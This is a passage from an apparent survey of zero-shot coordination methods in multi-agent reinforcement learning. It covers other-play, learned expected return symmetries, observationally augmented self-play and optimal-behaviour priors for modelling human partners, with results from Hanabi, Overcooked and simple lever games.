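The ranking of methods also depends on the game. In Chirra and colleagues' comparison on two-player Yokai with nine cards and perfect memory, other-play averaged 4.8 in cross-play, and off-belief learning averaged between 2.1 and 2.8. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 when paired across runs, and those by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.0, though these pairings did not include partners from other sources.

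### Learning which policies are equivalent

Other-play requires a list of the task's symmetries, which can be hard to find, and treats two conventions as equivalent only if relabelling leaves every detail of the task unchanged. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, use a looser test that accepts a relabelling of actions and observations if it turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one.

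Suppose a match on the left lever gives 1 point immediately and a match on the right lever gives 1 point a step later. Swapping the levers turns one optimal convention into the other, so it counts as an expected return symmetry, even though it is not a symmetry of the task because it changes when the reward arrives.

To find such relabellings, each designer trains several self-play policies and freezes them. The algorithm then searches for relabellings φ that maximize the average of J(φ(π), φ(π)) over these policies π. Other-play uses the best relabellings found in place of the task's own symmetries.

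In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play raised this to 8.61 with all 120 colour symmetries and to 21.64 with 11 learned relabellings. However, other-play with colour symmetries had already reached 21.77 using a different learning algorithm. Ordinary self-play with a larger entropy bonus later reached 24.45, although Forkel and colleagues acknowledge that this approach cannot find the best symmetric policy in some tasks.

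The result in OvercookedV2 is less impressive. In the simple kitchen where a cook can give up points to reveal the recipe, the learned relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, a gain of less than half the score for one soup. Self-play scores fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between self-play and cross-play narrowed mainly because the agents became much worse at working with their own partners.

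The method also fails in Treutlein and colleagues' game with two levers and two rounds. Swapping the levers turns a player who repeats into another player who repeats, so no relabelling turns repeating into switching. With three levers, this problem disappears. After a mismatch, both players can move to the one lever that neither has pulled. After a match, only repeating guarantees another match, because switching would leave two levers to choose from. If each match earns 1 point and a mismatch earns none, the expected total is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3.

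In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents look for common ground within each episode, using shared attention as a signal. This can help them coordinate even if the task has no symmetries to exploit.

### Using observed play to find the convention

If the members of a group always pull the same one of ten equal levers, an agent with a single record of their play can earn the full point with any of them. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) presents a method that uses such records in larger tasks.

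They assume that the group follows some equilibrium. The data therefore don't have to show how to act in every situation, only which equilibrium the group follows. Ideally, a designer would list all the equilibria and choose the one that makes the recorded moves most likely. Since most tasks have too many to list, observationally augmented self-play adds an imitation term to ordinary training. Each player i maximises

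expected reward + λ × the sum of log πᵢ(a | s) over its recorded moves,

where πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in situation s, and λ is the weight on imitation.

The game with two equal levers shows what the extra term does. Suppose the data contain one round, in which both players pulled left. If both learners currently pull left with probability p, the gradient for each is

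p(1 − p)(2p − 1) + λ(1 − p) = (1 − p)(2p² − p + λ).

The first term comes from self-play and pushes the learners towards the right lever if p is below 1/2. But 2p² − p is never lower than −1/8, so if λ is above 1/8, the learners move to the left lever wherever they start.

A smaller weight can leave learners between the two conventions. With λ = 0.1, learners that start out pulling left less than about 36 percent of the time end up doing so 14 percent of the time. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that a constant imitation term can create new equilibria like this one, and that reducing the term's weight to zero over time keeps them from lasting. Here, however, reducing the weight from 0.1 would send the learners to the right-hand lever, so the weight must be large enough at the start. A fixed weight of 1 worked in all of Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments.

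The first experiment was a traffic game in which ten agents drive to goals on a grid and lose points for collisions. Across 20 self-play runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. The researchers then trained a newcomer to join nine agents from an existing group. Twenty recorded moves, two from each member of the group, were enough for the newcomer to learn which side the group drove on. This was far too little data for it to learn to drive by imitation alone.

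In the second experiment, a speaker told a listener which of three landmarks to visit, using one of 20 symbols. This allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes with a different symbol for each landmark. A speaker could learn the group's code by imitation alone, since it only had to map three landmarks to symbols. Imitation alone failed badly for a listener, which also had to learn how to move. The combined method succeeded in both roles with relatively few observations.

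The third experiment used a hunting game in which a plant is worth 1 point to whoever collects it and a stag is worth 5 to each player if they reach it together. Ordinary joint training never led to stag hunting, because an agent earns nothing by hunting while its partner is still collecting plants. To create a group of hunters, the researchers temporarily changed the rewards. New agents trained with a moderate number of recorded moves often learned to hunt in the original game, and they earned more with the hunters than two ordinary self-play agents earned together.

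This last result shows that records of play can lead training to a convention that self-play never finds, which is an advantage over a population of self-play agents. However, the experiments favoured the method, because the data came from the same trained group that the newcomer later joined, and the partners were not humans but agents that had learned stable policies by reinforcement learning.

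### Optimal play as a starting point for human models

People may not follow any equilibrium. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) object that methods like Lerer and Peysakhovich's make strong assumptions about human behaviour that may not hold. Yang and colleagues assume only that people's behaviour is usually closer to optimal than to random.

Their method starts with a self-play agent trained across many Overcooked kitchens. A copy of this agent's network then learns to predict recorded human moves. Since the network can already cook, it only has to learn from the human data how people differ from an optimal player. The designer then trains a cooperator as a best response to this human model. Carroll and colleagues had also trained a cooperator with a human model, but they trained that model on human data alone.

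Yang and colleagues tested this with a simulated person whose settings they had partly fitted to human data. They recorded one game in each of 40 kitchens and used half the data for training. In five test kitchens, a model that started from random weights never delivered a soup. It had learned mostly to wait, which the simulated person did on more than half of all steps. Models that started from the self-play agent could deliver soup, though they were no better at predicting individual moves. So a model's accuracy on recorded moves can be a poor guide to how it will play.

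Cooperators trained with the improved models earned the most with the simulated person in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by a small margin. In these kitchens, the plain self-play agent, which treats its partner as near-optimal, did better than a cooperator trained with a bad human model that mostly waited.

That may be because the kitchens posed little risk of incompatible conventions. Yang and colleagues found that people differed from self-play agents mainly in speed and very little in strategy. In a task with several conventions, the human model would inherit the initial self-play agent's convention and might keep it wherever the human data are too sparse to correct it.

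### What each approach must know about the partner

The approaches differ in what the designer must supply and in what must be true of the stranger:

| Approach | What the designer needs | What must be true of the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partner population | Simulated partners | It plays enough like some of them |
| Other-play | The task's symmetries | Its designer also used other-play and resolved any ties the same way |
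| Off-belief learning | A simulator that can replay imagined situations | It interprets moves in much the same way, ideally at the same level |
| K-level reasoning | A random starting policy | Its play resembles one of the levels |
| Expected return symmetries | Several self-play policies | Its designer used the same method and found similar relabellings |
| Observationally augmented self-play | Some records of the group's play | It follows the equilibrium in those records |
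| Optimal behaviour prior | A self-play agent and some human data | It resembles the recorded people and plays better than chance |

Companies that build robots for the same roads could agree to use other-play or off-belief learning. People cannot make such an agreement, so these methods help with human partners only if the policies they produce happen to be easy for people to follow. The test with 20 Hanabi players suggests that other-play can produce such policies, although it scored poorly when paired with the agent that imitates people.

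Records of play can also help an agent work with human partners, but the agent then learns the conventions of the group that was recorded, just as a driving policy trained in Singapore keeps left in Boston. If a designer has records from both cities but doesn't know which one the car will drive in, the agent still has to prepare for both conventions and recognise which one applies.
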